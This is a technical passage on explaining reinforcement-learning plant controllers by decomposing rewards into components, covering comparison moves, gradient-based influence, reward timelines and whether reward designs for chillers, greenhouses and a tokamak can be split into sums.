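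When one move is better than the other on every component, it has no disadvantages to outweigh. Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both parts of the MSX as empty in that case, although their formula, read strictly, would still select the largest advantage. Software should probably just report that the move is better on every component.

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) applied an earlier version of this idea to the recommendations of planning software, such as which courses a student should take next. Each term in an explanation gave a situation, the expected number of times it would occur, and its reward. The software listed terms until they proved the recommended action better than every alternative, even if everything left out earned the lowest possible reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare only two moves and use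 the disadvantages that the critic predicts instead of assuming the worst, which makes their explanations shorter. The older rule would work poorly for the reactor because a penalty measured in squared degrees has no natural maximum, so assuming the worst about omitted penalties would force almost every penalty into the explanation.

Khan and colleagues found that short proofs were often possible. In a system that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, no proof needed more than 6 of the 19 possible terms across 382 randomly generated starting states. Proofs tended to need more terms when the best two actions were closer in value. For course advice, the second-best action was worth 46 percent of the best on average when one term was enough, and 81 percent when two were needed.

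Work on plant operators began at about the same time. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) presents an assistant designed for power-plant operators, who have to absorb a lot of information quickly in an emergency. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier version of this approach as reporting only the variable that the recommended action affects most. An operator can read that quickly, but a single variable can't show a trade-off.

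### How finely to split the reward

The MSX counts components, so it depends on how engineers divide the reward. Suppose the reactor has thermometers at the top and bottom, and the engineers give each its own limit penalty. The advantage of 9 might become 5 for the top and 4 for the bottom. The plant, the controller and the total stay the same, but no single advantage now exceeds 7. The smallest sufficient set is off-spec product and the top limit, which sum to 11. Without the top limit, 6 remains. The second part of the MSX must exceed 6, and energy only equals it, so that part must also include abrupt moves.

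Merging components can change the explanation just as much. If an accountant combined energy and off-spec product into a single operating cost, their differences of −6 and +6 would cancel, and the explanation would no longer show the move's largest disadvantage.

| Grouping | Reasons for raising the flow | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Original five components | temperature limit | energy |
| Temperature limit split in two | off-spec product, top limit | energy, abrupt moves |
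| Energy and off-spec product merged | temperature limit | abrupt moves |

All three explanations are correct under the definition, but the second is sensitive to small changes in the values. If the energy difference were −6.1 instead of −6, energy alone would exceed 6 and the explanation would no longer include abrupt moves. A small error in the critic could have the same effect.

In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues split one reward into four, for the craft's angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. Near the landing site, distance and speed then appeared as separate reasons in the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX).

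The people who will act on the explanation should have the most influence over how penalties are grouped. Two penalties belong in separate components if an operator would respond to them differently, for instance by checking a different instrument or calling a different person. If the response would be the same, one component is enough. Process engineers should also look for components that often move in opposite directions and keep them separate, because merging them hides the trade-offs that operators most need to see.

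It is better to fix the grouping before anyone sees the explanations, because someone who wants to defend a controller could otherwise try several groupings and show the most flattering one. A fixed grouping also lets operators compare explanations from different days. They can still look at more detail, since software can add fine component values into larger groups whenever it displays them. Splitting a coarse value into finer ones would take more training, so the critic should learn the finest split that anyone is likely to want.

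### Which move to compare with

The choice of comparison move matters at least as much as the grouping. Suppose the controller raised the flow by 2 points in the previous step, and operators at this plant usually cut the feed when the temperature rises. The next table compares the same 10-point rise with four alternatives.

| Comparison move | Energy | Off-spec | Throughput | Limit | Abrupt | Total | MSX |
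|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the flow | −6 | +6 | +2 | +9 | −1 | +10 | limit against energy |
| Repeat the last 2-point rise | −4 | +6 | +1 | +4 | −1 | +6 | off-spec against energy |
| Cut the feed | −6 | 0 | +13 | 0 | 0 | +7 | throughput against energy |
| Raise the flow by 15 points | +2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +2 | energy against limit |

The main reason for the move differs in every row. In the last row it is energy, which is the main reason against the move in the first three.

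Comparing the chosen move with holding explains why the controller acts at all now. Holding is a sensible default for this comparison in a control room because operators can easily picture it. Comparing the chosen move with a repeat of the previous one explains why the controller is doing more than last time, which is useful when it suddenly becomes more aggressive. If the controller's moves are valve positions, though, repeating the last one is the same as holding.

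Comparing the controller's move with the operator's usual move shows why the controller chose differently. In the example, cutting the feed would protect the reactor equally well but lose a lot of production. Operators probably care most about this comparison when they disagree with the controller. Students in the study by Khan and colleagues kept asking why one action was better than another, especially when they preferred an action other than the one recommended. The software needs data on what the operator would have done, which it can get from plant records or by asking the operator.

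Comparing the chosen move with the next-best one shows what decided the choice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses this comparison by default to show people what would have happened if a simulated car had made a different move. Amitai and colleagues consider the next-best move the most likely alternative and often the most informative for non-experts. Their car had only five moves to choose from. On a plant with finely graded moves, the next-best move may be almost identical to the chosen one, and their estimated values may differ by less than the critic's errors. In the reactor, this comparison explains why the controller raised the flow by 10 points instead of 15, but it would baffle an operator who asked why the controller raised the flow at all.

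Amitai and colleagues also allow a comparison with the worst move. This seems a poor choice for a plant, since almost any move looks good compared with shutting off the coolant. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) avoids such easy comparisons by comparing a plan only with Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning plans that no other plan can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. In its user study, the explanations significantly improved people's understanding of the planner's trade-offs and their confidence in that understanding. The study concerned whole plans, but the same filter could remove uninformative moves from the list an operator chooses from when asking for a comparison.

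The reason for a move can change depending on which alternative it is compared with, so a display should always name that alternative. Someone can check the claim "because of the temperature limit, compared with holding the flow", but "because of the temperature limit" alone is incomplete.

### What happens after the first step

Another weakness of the RDX is that the two cases it compares differ only in the first move. In the tables, "hold" means "hold for 20 seconds and then let the controller choose the flow," but the operator probably means "leave the flow alone." The controller could raise the flow at the next step and avoid most of the consequences of holding, so differences as large as those in the example would be unusual for a single step.

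Amitai and colleagues had this problem with their simulated car. When they selected situations with large gaps between Q-values, the car usually returned to its original path after one different move, and the two futures looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a whole sequence of alternative moves instead.

Kim and colleagues did this with their simulated four-tank system. They could fix one pump's voltage for 200 seconds, or ten control steps, before returning control to the learned policy. They could also replace the policy with an on-off controller for the same period, or ask for more cautious behaviour. In the cautious version, each comparison move goes only a fraction of the way from the previous comparison move to the controller's original move. With a fraction of 0.3, a jump from 40 to 50 would become 43, then 45.1, and so on. This smooths the original moves without reacting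 to the resulting tank levels, so it only roughly shows what a cautious controller would do.

These longer comparisons need a simulator, because ordinary component values cover only a single different move. Once the simulator has produced each component's total, the RDX and MSX work as before. The larger moves that Lu and colleagues gave their robot also partly avoid the problem, because choosing an object to grasp is easier to interpret than a small movement to the left. A plant controller that changed a temperature set-point every 15 minutes would have a similar advantage over one that adjusted a valve every 20 seconds.

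Another reply is to show when each reward should arrive. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, divide each component value into the rewards expected at each future step:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h R_{h,i}(s,a)$$

$R_{h,i}$ is the expected reward from component *i* after *h* steps. The method learns these forecasts for rejected moves as well, so an operator could see that raising the coolant flow uses more energy immediately but prevents a limit violation two minutes later.

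Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated taxi that could get stuck in traffic and run out of fuel. In one state, moving south led to an early pickup but about a 50 percent chance of running out of fuel at step 6, while moving east led the taxi to refuel first. The timeline made the two strategies clear, which a single total could not have done. The forecasts were very accurate on average, but for rejected moves, the worst error in the predicted probability of one type of event averaged 0.78 across ten training runs. An operator who asked about an unusual alternative could therefore get a badly wrong answer.

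In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) argue that even correct component values can be ambiguous if the observer doesn't know what the controller is trying to reach. Their simulated robot had to visit two places, one on each side of an arena, in either order. An obstacle stood near the route to the left. The reward had one component for navigation and one for the obstacle. From the centre, the robot slightly preferred to move right, and its obstacle values were low. An observer couldn't tell whether it would continue to the right or turn back and pass the obstacle.

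A later experiment used a controller with two levels. The upper level chose a point in the arena as the current goal, and was trained to pick points that the lower level could reach within ten steps. The lower level, which used drQ, moved the robot towards the goal. The observer could see the goal alongside the component values. When the obstacle stood between the robot and its goal, the robot moved south, and the RDX showed that avoiding the obstacle outweighed the slower progress. With a goal on the other side, the robot moved east and the obstacle hardly mattered. The obstacle value of moving east was ten times larger in the first case, although the move led to the same place in both cases.

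A plant version might display the current goal, such as "cool to 90 °C before the feed increases" or "stay below 95 °C until the batch ends", beside the RDX for a rise in coolant flow. The same rise could serve either goal, so seeing the goal would help the operator know what to expect next. The arrangement would be familiar, because many plants already have one level that chooses set-points and another that follows them.

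It doesn't fully answer the objection, however. Rietz and colleagues designed both the hierarchy and the reward components by hand, and they didn't test whether the goals helped people. The controller has to learn with goals from the start, so engineers can't add them to a finished single-level controller. The upper level in the experiment also had a single undivided reward, so an observer could see which goal it chose but not which objective had favoured that goal.

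Rietz and colleagues raise a problem that goals don't solve. A low obstacle value could mean either that the robot has learned to avoid the obstacle perfectly or that it hasn't yet learned that the obstacle is harmful. Similarly, a temperature-limit value near zero could come from a controller that reliably keeps the reactor cool or from one that has never learned what happens above 95 °C.

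## Which objective drives a continuous set-point change?

An RDX needs a comparison move, and on most plants there are infinitely many to choose from. The cooled reactor's controller could set the coolant flow to 48 percent, 48.1 percent or anything else in its range, and it sets the feed rate at the same time. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a measure called *influence* that doesn't need a comparison move. A component's influence is how strongly it pulls on the move the controller has chosen. They consider influence easier than the RDX to use with continuous moves and to average over many situations.

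### From removing an objective to measuring a slope

In the ideal version, engineers would remove one component from the reward, find the best policy for what remains, and see how far its move differs from the original one:

$$I_i^*(s)=\lVert \pi^*(s)-\pi^*_{\neg i}(s)\rVert$$

π* is the best policy for the full reward, and π*₍¬i₎ is the best policy for the reward without component *i*. The double bars denote the length of the difference across all actuators. If removing energy cost from the reward would change the coolant flow from 48 to 60 percent and leave the feed unchanged, the influence of energy cost would be 12 percentage points.

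This would mean training another controller for every component, so MacGlashan and colleagues take two shortcuts. They keep the present policy for all later steps, and ask only which single move would have the highest composite value without component *i*. They then replace the search for that move with one small step uphill on the value, which is also how SAC-D improves its policy. Influence becomes the gap between the step with all components and the step without component *i*:

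$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\rVert=\lambda\,\lVert w_i\nabla_a Q_i(s,a)\rVert$$

Here ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the move, and λ is the step size. The last form follows because all the other components cancel in the subtraction. So a component's influence is the steepness of its own weighted value at the chosen move. Dividing each influence by their sum gives the *fractional influence*, in which λ cancels.

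MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the measure with three components and two actuators. Component 1 has little influence because it peaks at a different move from the one chosen, and component 2 outweighs it. Component 2 has a large influence because without it the policy would move towards component 1's peak. Component 3 contributes a large value but has little influence, because it is nearly flat and the controller gets most of that value whatever it does. Throughput in the reactor was much like component 3.

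### Why the slopes cancel at the best move

The formula has a limit that MacGlashan and colleagues don't discuss. If the chosen move has the highest composite value and lies inside the actuators' ranges, the composite value must be level there, since otherwise a slightly different move would be better. The weighted slopes of the components therefore add up to zero:

$$\sum_i w_i\nabla_a Q_i(s,a)=0$$

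With two components, the slopes must be equal and opposite, so each component has exactly half the influence, however important it is to the plant. With more components, each slope is the negative of the sum of the others, so its length can't exceed the sum of their lengths. No component can therefore have more than half the influence.

A simpler version of the reactor might have one actuator, the coolant flow, and three components. If the weighted slopes per 10 percentage points at the chosen flow are −4 for energy, +3 for the temperature limit and +1 for product quality, the fractional influences are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent. An operator who saw only these percentages might conclude that energy cost drove the flow to its new value, even though energy was the only objective pulling the flow down.

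Energy ranks first only because it is the only component pulling the set-point down. With a single actuator, the upward pulls always account for half of the total influence and the downward pulls for the other half, so a component that is alone in its direction gets a full half. A display should at least show the signs, so that an operator can see that the limit and quality pull up while energy pulls down.

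The slope version can also disagree with the ideal one. Suppose the energy value falls with the square of the distance from a flow of 30 percent, and the limit value falls with nine times the square of the distance from 40 percent. Their sum peaks at 39 percent. Removing the energy component would move the best flow one point, to 40 percent, while removing the limit component would move it nine points, to 30 percent. The limit clearly matters more, but the slopes at 39 percent are −18 and +18, so the slope version gives each component half the influence. The illustration by MacGlashan and colleagues avoids this only because its chosen move is near the peak and not exactly on it, so the composite value still has a slope there.

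For one or two actuators, engineers could search for the best flow with each component left out in turn. They would evaluate the critic at perhaps a hundred flows each time and report how far the best flow moves. This needs no retraining, but it works less well when only one component keeps the flow high. Without that component, the best flow may be one that the controller never tried in training, where the critic's estimates are unreliable.

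In real controllers, the objectives' slopes don't cancel exactly. SAC-D's policy chooses moves partly at random, so the slopes roughly cancel on average across those moves, not exactly at the central one. The entropy bonus is also one of the components that must balance, so if a display omits it, a plant objective can have slightly more than half of the remaining influence. Training may also stop before the slopes balance. A composite slope well away from zero at an interior move is still a useful warning that the policy and its critic disagree.

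Changes in influence can be informative even when the limit applies. MacGlashan and colleagues followed a simulated two-legged robot over an obstacle course and found that forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at two points: when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and when it could no longer advance and stood still rather than fall.

They also used influence during training, when the policy is still far from its best move and the slopes needn't cancel. Early on, the penalty for falling dominated and the robot hardly tried to walk. When they cut that penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it towards 1, the robot made more progress and learned faster. Plant engineers could use the same kind of plot to see whether a severe penalty for violating limits is stopping a controller from exploring higher production rates.

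### When an actuator is at its bound

If the best move is to open the coolant valve fully, the slope of the composite value need not be zero there. The value may still be rising at 100 percent, with only the valve's limit stopping the controller from going further. Suppose the slopes at that point are −4 for energy, +9 for the temperature limit and +2 for quality. They add up to +7, and the fractional influences are about 27, 60 and 13 percent. The temperature limit now has more than half of the influence, and the percentages rank the objectives sensibly. A display could show the remaining +7 to tell the operator that the controller would add more cooling if the valve could supply it.

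Learned controllers may commonly choose extreme set-points. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found that trained controllers on simulated robots often chose the minimum or maximum of an actuator's range, even though they could choose any value in between. Controllers restricted to those two values performed about as well on most tasks.

Optimal control theory offers a reason. When the move acts linearly on the system and is not penalised, the best move is usually at one of its bounds. A penalty on the square of the move generally leads to values in between. The reactor's reward penalises squared changes in flow and feed, so its controller would probably often choose moves inside the range, where the slopes cancel. This could vary with the situation. In a cart-and-pole task that Seyde and colleagues studied, the controller used extreme moves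 to swing the pole upright and small ones to keep it there. A plant controller might similarly push its valves to their bounds during a start-up and settle between them afterwards.

### Leaving the old set-point

The slopes at the chosen move describe a balance. To find out why the controller changed the flow, it helps to look at the slopes at the old set-point as well, and at every flow in between. Write *b* for the comparison move, here the old set-point, and let τ run from 0 at *b* to 1 at the chosen move *a*. Adding up a component's slope along the way gives back its entry in the RDX:

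$$\Delta_i(s,a,b)=w_i\int_0^1\nabla_aQ_i\big(s,\,b+\tau(a-b)\big)\cdot(a-b)\,d\tau$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the slopes of a function between two points add up to its change. Influence and the RDX are therefore compatible, because influence is the pull at a single move and the RDX is the total of that pull between two moves.

Suppose the controller of the simpler reactor raises the flow from 40 to 50 percent, and each slope changes steadily over those 10 points. The RDX entry is then the average of the slopes at the two ends:

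| Component | Slope at 40% | Slope at 50% | RDX entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| Temperature limit | +13 | +3 | +8 |
| Product quality | +5 | +1 | +3 |
| Total | +16 | 0 | +8 |

At the old set-point, the temperature limit has 65 percent of the influence and energy has 10 percent. At the new one, energy has 50 percent and the limit has 37.5 percent. The controller therefore left the old set-point mainly because of the temperature limit. No single objective explains why it stays at the new one, because every objective with a nonzero slope there is part of the balance, and removing any of them would change the flow.

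The old set-point gives a clearer answer because it is no longer the best move, so the slopes there don't have to cancel and can mostly point in one direction. It was probably the best move a short time ago. If the slopes at 40 percent were then −2, +1.5 and +0.5, they summed to zero, and the composite slope has risen by 16 as the reactor warmed up, 11.5 from the limit and 4.5 from quality. An operator who asks "why now?" wants to know about this change, which a comparison made only in the present state doesn't show.

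### Several actuators at once

With more than one actuator, the influence measure combines all of a component's slopes into a single length. This hides which actuator the component is pulling on, so it is better to keep the slopes in a table of objectives by actuators. Suppose the reactor's controller sets both coolant flow and feed rate, and the weighted slopes per 10 percentage points are:

| Component | Coolant flow | Feed rate |
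|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | −4 | −1 |
| Temperature limit | +3 | −4 |
| Product quality | +1 | −2 |
| Throughput | 0 | +7 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Each column sums to zero if its actuator is strictly between its limits. If the feed pump were at its maximum, the feed column could have a positive total while the coolant column still summed to zero.

The combined influences are 22 percent for energy, 27 for the temperature limit, 12 for quality and 38 for throughput. Throughput has the largest share but no influence on the coolant, so this ranking doesn't help an operator asking about the coolant. The table shows that the temperature limit pushes toward more coolant and less feed, and that throughput is the only objective keeping the feed up.

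The combined figure also depends on the range engineers assign to each actuator, because MacGlashan and colleagues scale every action to run from −1 to +1. If the engineers halved the permitted feed range, 10 percentage points would be half as much feed, and every slope in the second column would halve. Energy would then have the highest influence, at 32 percent, and throughput would fall to 28 percent, even though the plant and the current move were the same. Percentages within one column wouldn't change, because the scale affects every slope in that column equally.

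Dividing an RDX entry between actuators is harder. Suppose the limit value is −10 if both actuators hold, −1 with only the extra coolant, −3 with only the feed cut, and 0 with both. Together, the two changes are worth 10. Counting the coolant first gives 9 to the coolant and 1 to the feed cut. Counting the feed cut first gives 7 to the feed cut and 3 to the coolant. The component's total doesn't depend on the path, but each actuator's share does. When two actuators can substitute for each other like this, operators would learn more from seeing all four cases than from any single split.

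### Slopes are harder to learn than values

A critic learns to predict values, but accurate values don't guarantee accurate slopes. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that a function can match any finite number of samples and still have slopes at those samples that differ arbitrarily from the true ones. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) concludes that training a critic for policy improvement should reduce the error in its slope with respect to the move, not just the error in its value.

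Suppose the critic's energy value has a ripple of ±0.1 that repeats every 2 percentage points of coolant flow. The ripple would be hard to notice in an energy value of −9. But its steepest slope is about 3 per 10 points, as large as the pull of the temperature limit in the example. It could double the apparent influence of energy or nearly remove it.

Saglam and Kalogerias avoid using the critic's slope by comparing its values at the chosen move and at randomly shifted moves nearby. Their error bound shows that a small shift magnifies errors in the values, while a large one blurs the true slope. Controllers trained this way matched or beat leading methods on standard simulated tasks. An explanation could likewise use value differences over several points of flow. Over the full 10-point change, the ripple can alter the energy difference by at most 0.2, which is a reason to trust an RDX between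 two clearly different moves more than the slope at one of them.

Even a wrong slope may correctly explain the controller's behavior, because SAC-D trains its policy by following the critic's slopes. A ripple in the energy value could therefore have held the flow at 50 percent.

### When the benefit arrives

Neither a slope nor a component value shows when a reward will arrive. This matters most when a variable first moves the wrong way, which control engineers call an *inverse response*. If the reactor's feed is cold, cutting it removes some cooling at once, so the temperature rises before the weaker reaction brings it down. An operator who sees the temperature rise just after the controller cuts the feed might well override the controller.

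In the four-tank system of Kim and colleagues, each pump feeds more than one tank, and after some set-point changes, the level in a lower tank first moves away from its target, which is called an inverse response. In one test, the user asked why the controller didn't do the opposite for 200 seconds to prevent the inverse response in the first tank. In the simulation, the opposite moves immediately reduced the inverse response in the first tank but worsened the one in the second, and overall control suffered. A total for each tank would show that the controller's own moves were better, but not that the early error in the first tank was part of the controller's strategy.

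The step-by-step forecasts of Ruggeri and colleagues can show this kind of timing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, build similar forecasts into the critic. It outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next *N* steps, plus a remainder for everything later, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two options have similar values, 3.52 and 3.26. Split by step, flying down gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, while flying up gives nothing until the last step, which gives 3.26.

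The critic's forecast for two steps ahead should match its forecast for one step ahead after the next move. Training therefore moves each later forecast toward the discounted forecast one place earlier in the new state's list, and the first forecast toward the reward that actually arrived. It moves the remainder toward the last two entries of the new list combined. Towers and colleagues found that correcting only the total did not produce the right timeline, which makes sense because many timelines have the same total.

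When existing controllers for three Atari video games were retrained in this way, the new versions scored close to the originals or slightly above them, and training ran about 10 percent slower. But a retrained controller is a near copy and could choose differently in some states, so engineers who need to explain the controller already running a plant should freeze its policy and train only the new forecasts.

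The same shift works for each reward component separately. Towers and colleagues leave this combination to future work, while Kim and colleagues already write the Q-value as a sum over both components and steps. For the reactor, splitting it both ways gives a table like the following, in which a simulator compares cutting the feed for one minute with leaving it alone. The differences are weighted and discounted:

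| Component | First minute | Next two minutes | Later | RDX entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Off-spec product | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Throughput | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Temperature limit | −2 | +5 | +3 | +6 |
| Total | −4 | +5 | +5 | +6 |

With only the last column, the operator would read that the cut protects the temperature limit but see the temperature rise. The timeline forecasts that the limit penalty will get worse for about a minute and then improve. If the temperature is still climbing after three minutes, the operator can tell that the forecast was wrong.

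A timeline with a separate output for every step and component would need many outputs, but Towers and colleagues also let each output cover a group of steps. With five components and groups of three 20-second steps, covering ten minutes would take 55 outputs, including one per component for the rewards after that. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later rewards would carry about 4 percent of the total weight.

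Kim and colleagues instead get their timelines from a simulator. Their breakdown showed a short-lived penalty for changing the pump voltages, as well as the controller's early focus on the second tank. The simulator predicted these values, though, and the estimates from the controller's critic may have differed.

A timeline of averages can spread a single event over several steps when its timing is uncertain. In the game Space Invaders, Towers and colleagues' controllers predicted the next two rewards at definite steps but spread later ones over several. On a plant, a predicted limit penalty of 0.5 at each of four steps could mean a small, certain violation lasting all four steps, or a larger one that will happen at an uncertain one of them.

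Effects at different times can also cancel in the influence measure. Suppose a slightly larger feed cut would worsen the limit penalty by 3 in the first minute and improve it by 3 later. The limit's total slope would be zero, and so would its influence, even though the operator will see the largest change in temperature. Calculating the slopes separately for each time window would show both effects.

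## Which plant rewards can be split into a sum?

The explanations described so far need a reward that is a weighted sum of its components. Ruggeri and colleagues define the reward as a function that combines component rewards into one number, and they assume that this function is linear. Engineers often design plant rewards that are not weighted sums. They may count an objective only once the plant meets its constraints, base the reward mostly on the worst-performing objective, or leave the limits out of the reward.

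The bars on an operator's display must add up to the total, and each must measure the quantity it is named after. A power bar, for example, should change when, and only when, the controller expects the plant to use more or less power. Checking the sum alone isn't enough, because an engineer can rewrite almost any reward as a sum by choosing its parts cleverly.

### Plain sums

The compressed-air controller in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* has one of the simplest rewards. At each step, the controller pays for electricity and may pay penalties for high pressure and for switching compressors too often:

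$$R=-(C_{\text{energy}}+P_{\text{pressure}}+P_{\text{switching}})$$

This reward splits directly into three component values, for energy use, stable pressure and switching. The energy value is unusually easy to interpret because the cost is in euros. The pressure and switching values depend on penalty coefficients, which the engineers set by trying different trade-offs between the three objectives.

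Even when the reward is a plain sum, knowing the formula behind each bar helps. The pressure penalty is proportional to the excess over a reference pressure and is zero below it. An operator therefore can't tell from a pressure bar near zero whether the pressure might fall too low for the machines on the line. The switching penalty depends on earlier switching. Each fixed-speed compressor has an hourly switching allowance that refills a little at every step, and the penalty applies when the compressor exceeds it. To forecast this penalty, a critic needs information about how much of the allowance is left.

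van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026), in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, use a sum with seven components for a simulated tomato greenhouse. One is revenue from fruit, and three are the costs of heating, carbon dioxide and lighting. The other three are penalties for letting the temperature, humidity or carbon dioxide level leave its permitted range. The penalties stand in for crop disease, which the greenhouse model doesn't simulate, so their bars aren't forecasts of lost income. The engineers chose coefficients large enough to discourage violations but of the same order of magnitude as the economic reward.

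The revenue bar is accurate, but it mostly reflects near-term revenue. With a discount factor of 0.995 and five-minute steps, the effective horizon is under 17 hours, while tomatoes take 40 to 60 days to develop. An operator who asked why the controller had turned on the lights might see the full cost of the electricity but almost none of the revenue from fruit that ripens weeks later.

The complete greenhouse system also sometimes overrides the learned policy. At each step, it simulates an hour of control by the policy and separately runs model predictive control, which uses a model of the greenhouse to search for a good sequence of moves. It makes the first move of whichever sequence scores better. On 25 weather records not used to train the policy, this combination performed 54 percent better than the policy alone.

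Component values for the learned policy would therefore often describe a move that the system didn't make. But the system scores both sequences with the same reward, so an engineer can compare their rewards component by component without a critic. The only extra term is a penalty on the second sequence for ending in a different state from the policy's simulation. The differences explain the choice between the two sequences over the next hour, which is probably what a grower would want to know first.

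*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) simulates a plant that sorts material and presses it into bales. In the single-controller version, the controller also receives a plain, unweighted sum of two rewards, one for purity and one for pressing. The pressing reward combines a term for how full the containers are with a term for each press, so a display of the reward terms could have two bars or three.

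Splitting a sum can also reveal that an objective is missing. The Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant for testing controllers, has a standard reward whose only terms are penalties for consumption and fatigue. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this encourages inaction. If a display showed each term as a bar, both bars would tend to favour doing less, and no bar would favour doing more. An engineer could see from this that the reward has no term for reaching the set-point.

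### Rewards that count one objective at a time

Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, trained a controller that sets the flow of chilled water through each of four chillers, which cool nine buildings at an Australian university. The reward ranks the constraints, and at each step only the highest-ranked violated constraint counts. Power consumption comes last, so it affects the reward only when the plant meets all the hard constraints. These require the chillers to supply the cooling the buildings need and to keep the returning water between 6.56 and 14 °C.

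This priority reward can still be written as a sum. If *G* is 1 when the plant meets the hard constraints and 0 when it doesn't, the power component is *G* times the reward for power, and each constraint penalty has a similar on-off factor. The proof for weighted sums applies because components can be nonlinear. But the power component now depends on both power use and how often the plant meets its constraints.

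Suppose two moves both lead to a steady power use of 200 kW. After move A, the plant always meets its constraints. After move B, the cooling is too low for about five steps, with a penalty of 10 for each. With a discount factor of 0.9, those five steps carry about 40 percent of the total weight. The table shows two ways to reward power, either a penalty of 2 per step or a bonus of 3 per step for low power use. Both apply only while the plant meets its constraints.

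| | After move A | After move B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power drawn | 200 kW | 200 kW | 0 |
| Constraint penalties | 0 | −40 | +40 |
| Power bar, if power is a cost | −20 | −12 | −8 |
| Power bar, if low power earns a bonus | +30 | +18 | +12 |

If the reward penalizes power use, breaking a constraint makes the power bar look better, because the penalty doesn't apply during the violation. An operator would wrongly conclude that move A uses more electricity. If the reward instead includes a bonus for low power, breaking a constraint makes the bar look worse, because the bonus isn't given during the violation. The operator would then wrongly conclude that move A saves electricity. The composite value correctly favours A in both cases.

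Musgrave and colleagues allow a positive reward only when the plant meets its hard constraints, so their power component probably behaves like the bonus. They measured savings in electricity rather than reward. Over two months, their controller used 66.49 MWh, 28 percent less than the 92.35 MWh used under the existing rules. An operator's display also needs a forecast of electricity use that continues during constraint violations.

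The ranking can distort the constraint bars too. Suppose cooling supply ranks above water temperature, and the plant currently fails on both. Only the supply penalty counts, so the temperature component is zero. If an action restores the supply and brings the water closer to its temperature limit, but not within it, the temperature penalty starts to count. The temperature bar then gets worse even though the temperature has improved. A clearer name for this bar would be "temperature penalty while supply is adequate".

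### Rewards that follow the worst objective

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and tested it on the real machine. Its reward has three scores: one for the plasma's boundary, one for its magnetic centre, and one for the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself. Each score depends on the distance Δ from the target in centimetres. With the published settings, the formula simplifies to

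$$f(\Delta)=\frac{2}{1+19^{\Delta/8}}$$

The score is 1 on target and 0.1 at 8 cm, as intended. The published formula also clips each score to between 0 and 1, but with these settings the score never leaves that range.

To combine the scores, the controller's designers use a smooth maximum with a parameter of −5. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, define this function for scores $x_i$ with weights $w_i$ as

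$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

The result is an average in which each score's weight depends on its size. A negative parameter α gives low scores more weight, so the function approximates a minimum despite its name. *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this version SmoothMin. Tracey and colleagues note that an α near zero weights all scores equally, while an α well below −5 makes the reward almost equal to the worst score.

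Suppose the boundary and centre each score 0.9 and the X-point scores 0.3, with equal weights. These scores correspond to errors of about 0.5 cm and 4.7 cm. That is fairly realistic, since the later DIII-D controllers usually kept the centre within 0.7 cm but had a typical vertical X-point error of 4 cm. For α = −5, the exponential factors are about 0.0111 for each 0.9 and 0.2231 for 0.3:

$$R=\frac{2(0.9\times0.0111)+0.3\times0.2231}{2(0.0111)+0.2231}\approx0.354$$

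An ordinary average would be 0.7. The X-point has 91 percent of the influence and supplies 0.273 of the reward, or 77 percent.

This reward can't be recovered from separate forecasts of the three scores. A simpler example has two objectives, two steps and no discounting. In one future, the scores are 1 and 0 at the first step and 0 and 1 at the second. In the other, both scores are 0.5 at both steps. Each objective's scores add up to 1 in either future, but the rewards add up to only 0.013 in the first and 1.0 in the second. The reward depends on whether the objectives do well at the same time, which can't be determined from separate totals.

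An engineer can still force a sum by treating each score times its share of the influence as a component. These products add up to the reward at every step, so a critic could learn a value for each. But every product depends on all three scores:

| Scores for boundary, centre and X-point | Boundary bar | Centre bar | X-point bar | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.273 | 0.354 |
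| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.344 | 0.471 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.278 | 0.347 |

Some rows differ from their totals by 0.001 because of rounding. In the second row, only the X-point has improved, but the boundary and centre bars have also risen by half. In the third row, the boundary has reached its target but its bar has fallen, so an operator reading the bars in the usual way would think the boundary had got worse.

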